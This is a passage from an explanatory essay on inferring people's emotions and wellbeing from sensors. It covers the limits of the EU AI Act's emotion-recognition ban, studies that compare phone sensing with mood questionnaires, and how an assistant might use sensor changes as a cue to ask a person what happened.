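The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). None of the changes described in Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) affects this ban. The main change postpones the rules for high-risk systems, including those for emotion recognition in other settings, until 2 December 2027.

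The ban has limits. A hospital may not use a camera to infer whether a nurse is sad, but the ban does not stop it from checking whether she is tired, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. The ban also does not cover software that infers her mood from the text of her messages, though data protection law may. It does not stop her from letting her own assistant watch her face at home.

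### Sensing compared with asking

Researchers judge most sensors by how well they predict the answers to a questionnaire, even though the sensors are supposed to spare people from filling one in. In GLOBEM, the questionnaire was usually a weekly form with four questions. An assistant can find out how the nurse would answer those questions by giving her the form, without collecting ten weeks of location data.

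Studies that tested both approaches give little reason to prefer the sensor. In 2016 Joost Asselbergs and colleagues collected phone data and daily mood ratings from 27 students for six weeks. Models that used the phone data predicted between 55% and 76% of the ratings correctly, but did worse than simple baselines that used only the student's earlier ratings.

Orianna DeMasi, Konrad Kording and Benjamin Recht found in 2017 that about 77% of the studies they examined made no comparison with a person's usual state. For some measures of mood, guessing each person's own average every time accounts for over 80% of the variation. If the nurse's mood is normally 6, a system that always predicts 6 will seem accurate but miss the day the nurse's mood drops to 2. A sensor has to detect that drop to be useful to an adviser.

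Sensors are sometimes more reliable than people's own reports. Van Dongen's volunteers could not tell how badly lack of sleep had affected them, and a watch that recorded four hours a night would have been a better guide to whether they should drive. This case requires little inference because sleep is closely related to the danger. Sensors can also keep working when someone is asleep, cannot speak, or has stopped answering messages.

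An assistant can use sensor data to decide when to ask a question. Suppose the nurse's steps fall by half for three days because she has twisted her ankle. The step count would look the same if she were too miserable to leave the house. The assistant could conclude that she is depressed and send her a list of helplines, or it could mention the change, ask whether anything has happened, and learn about the ankle from her reply.
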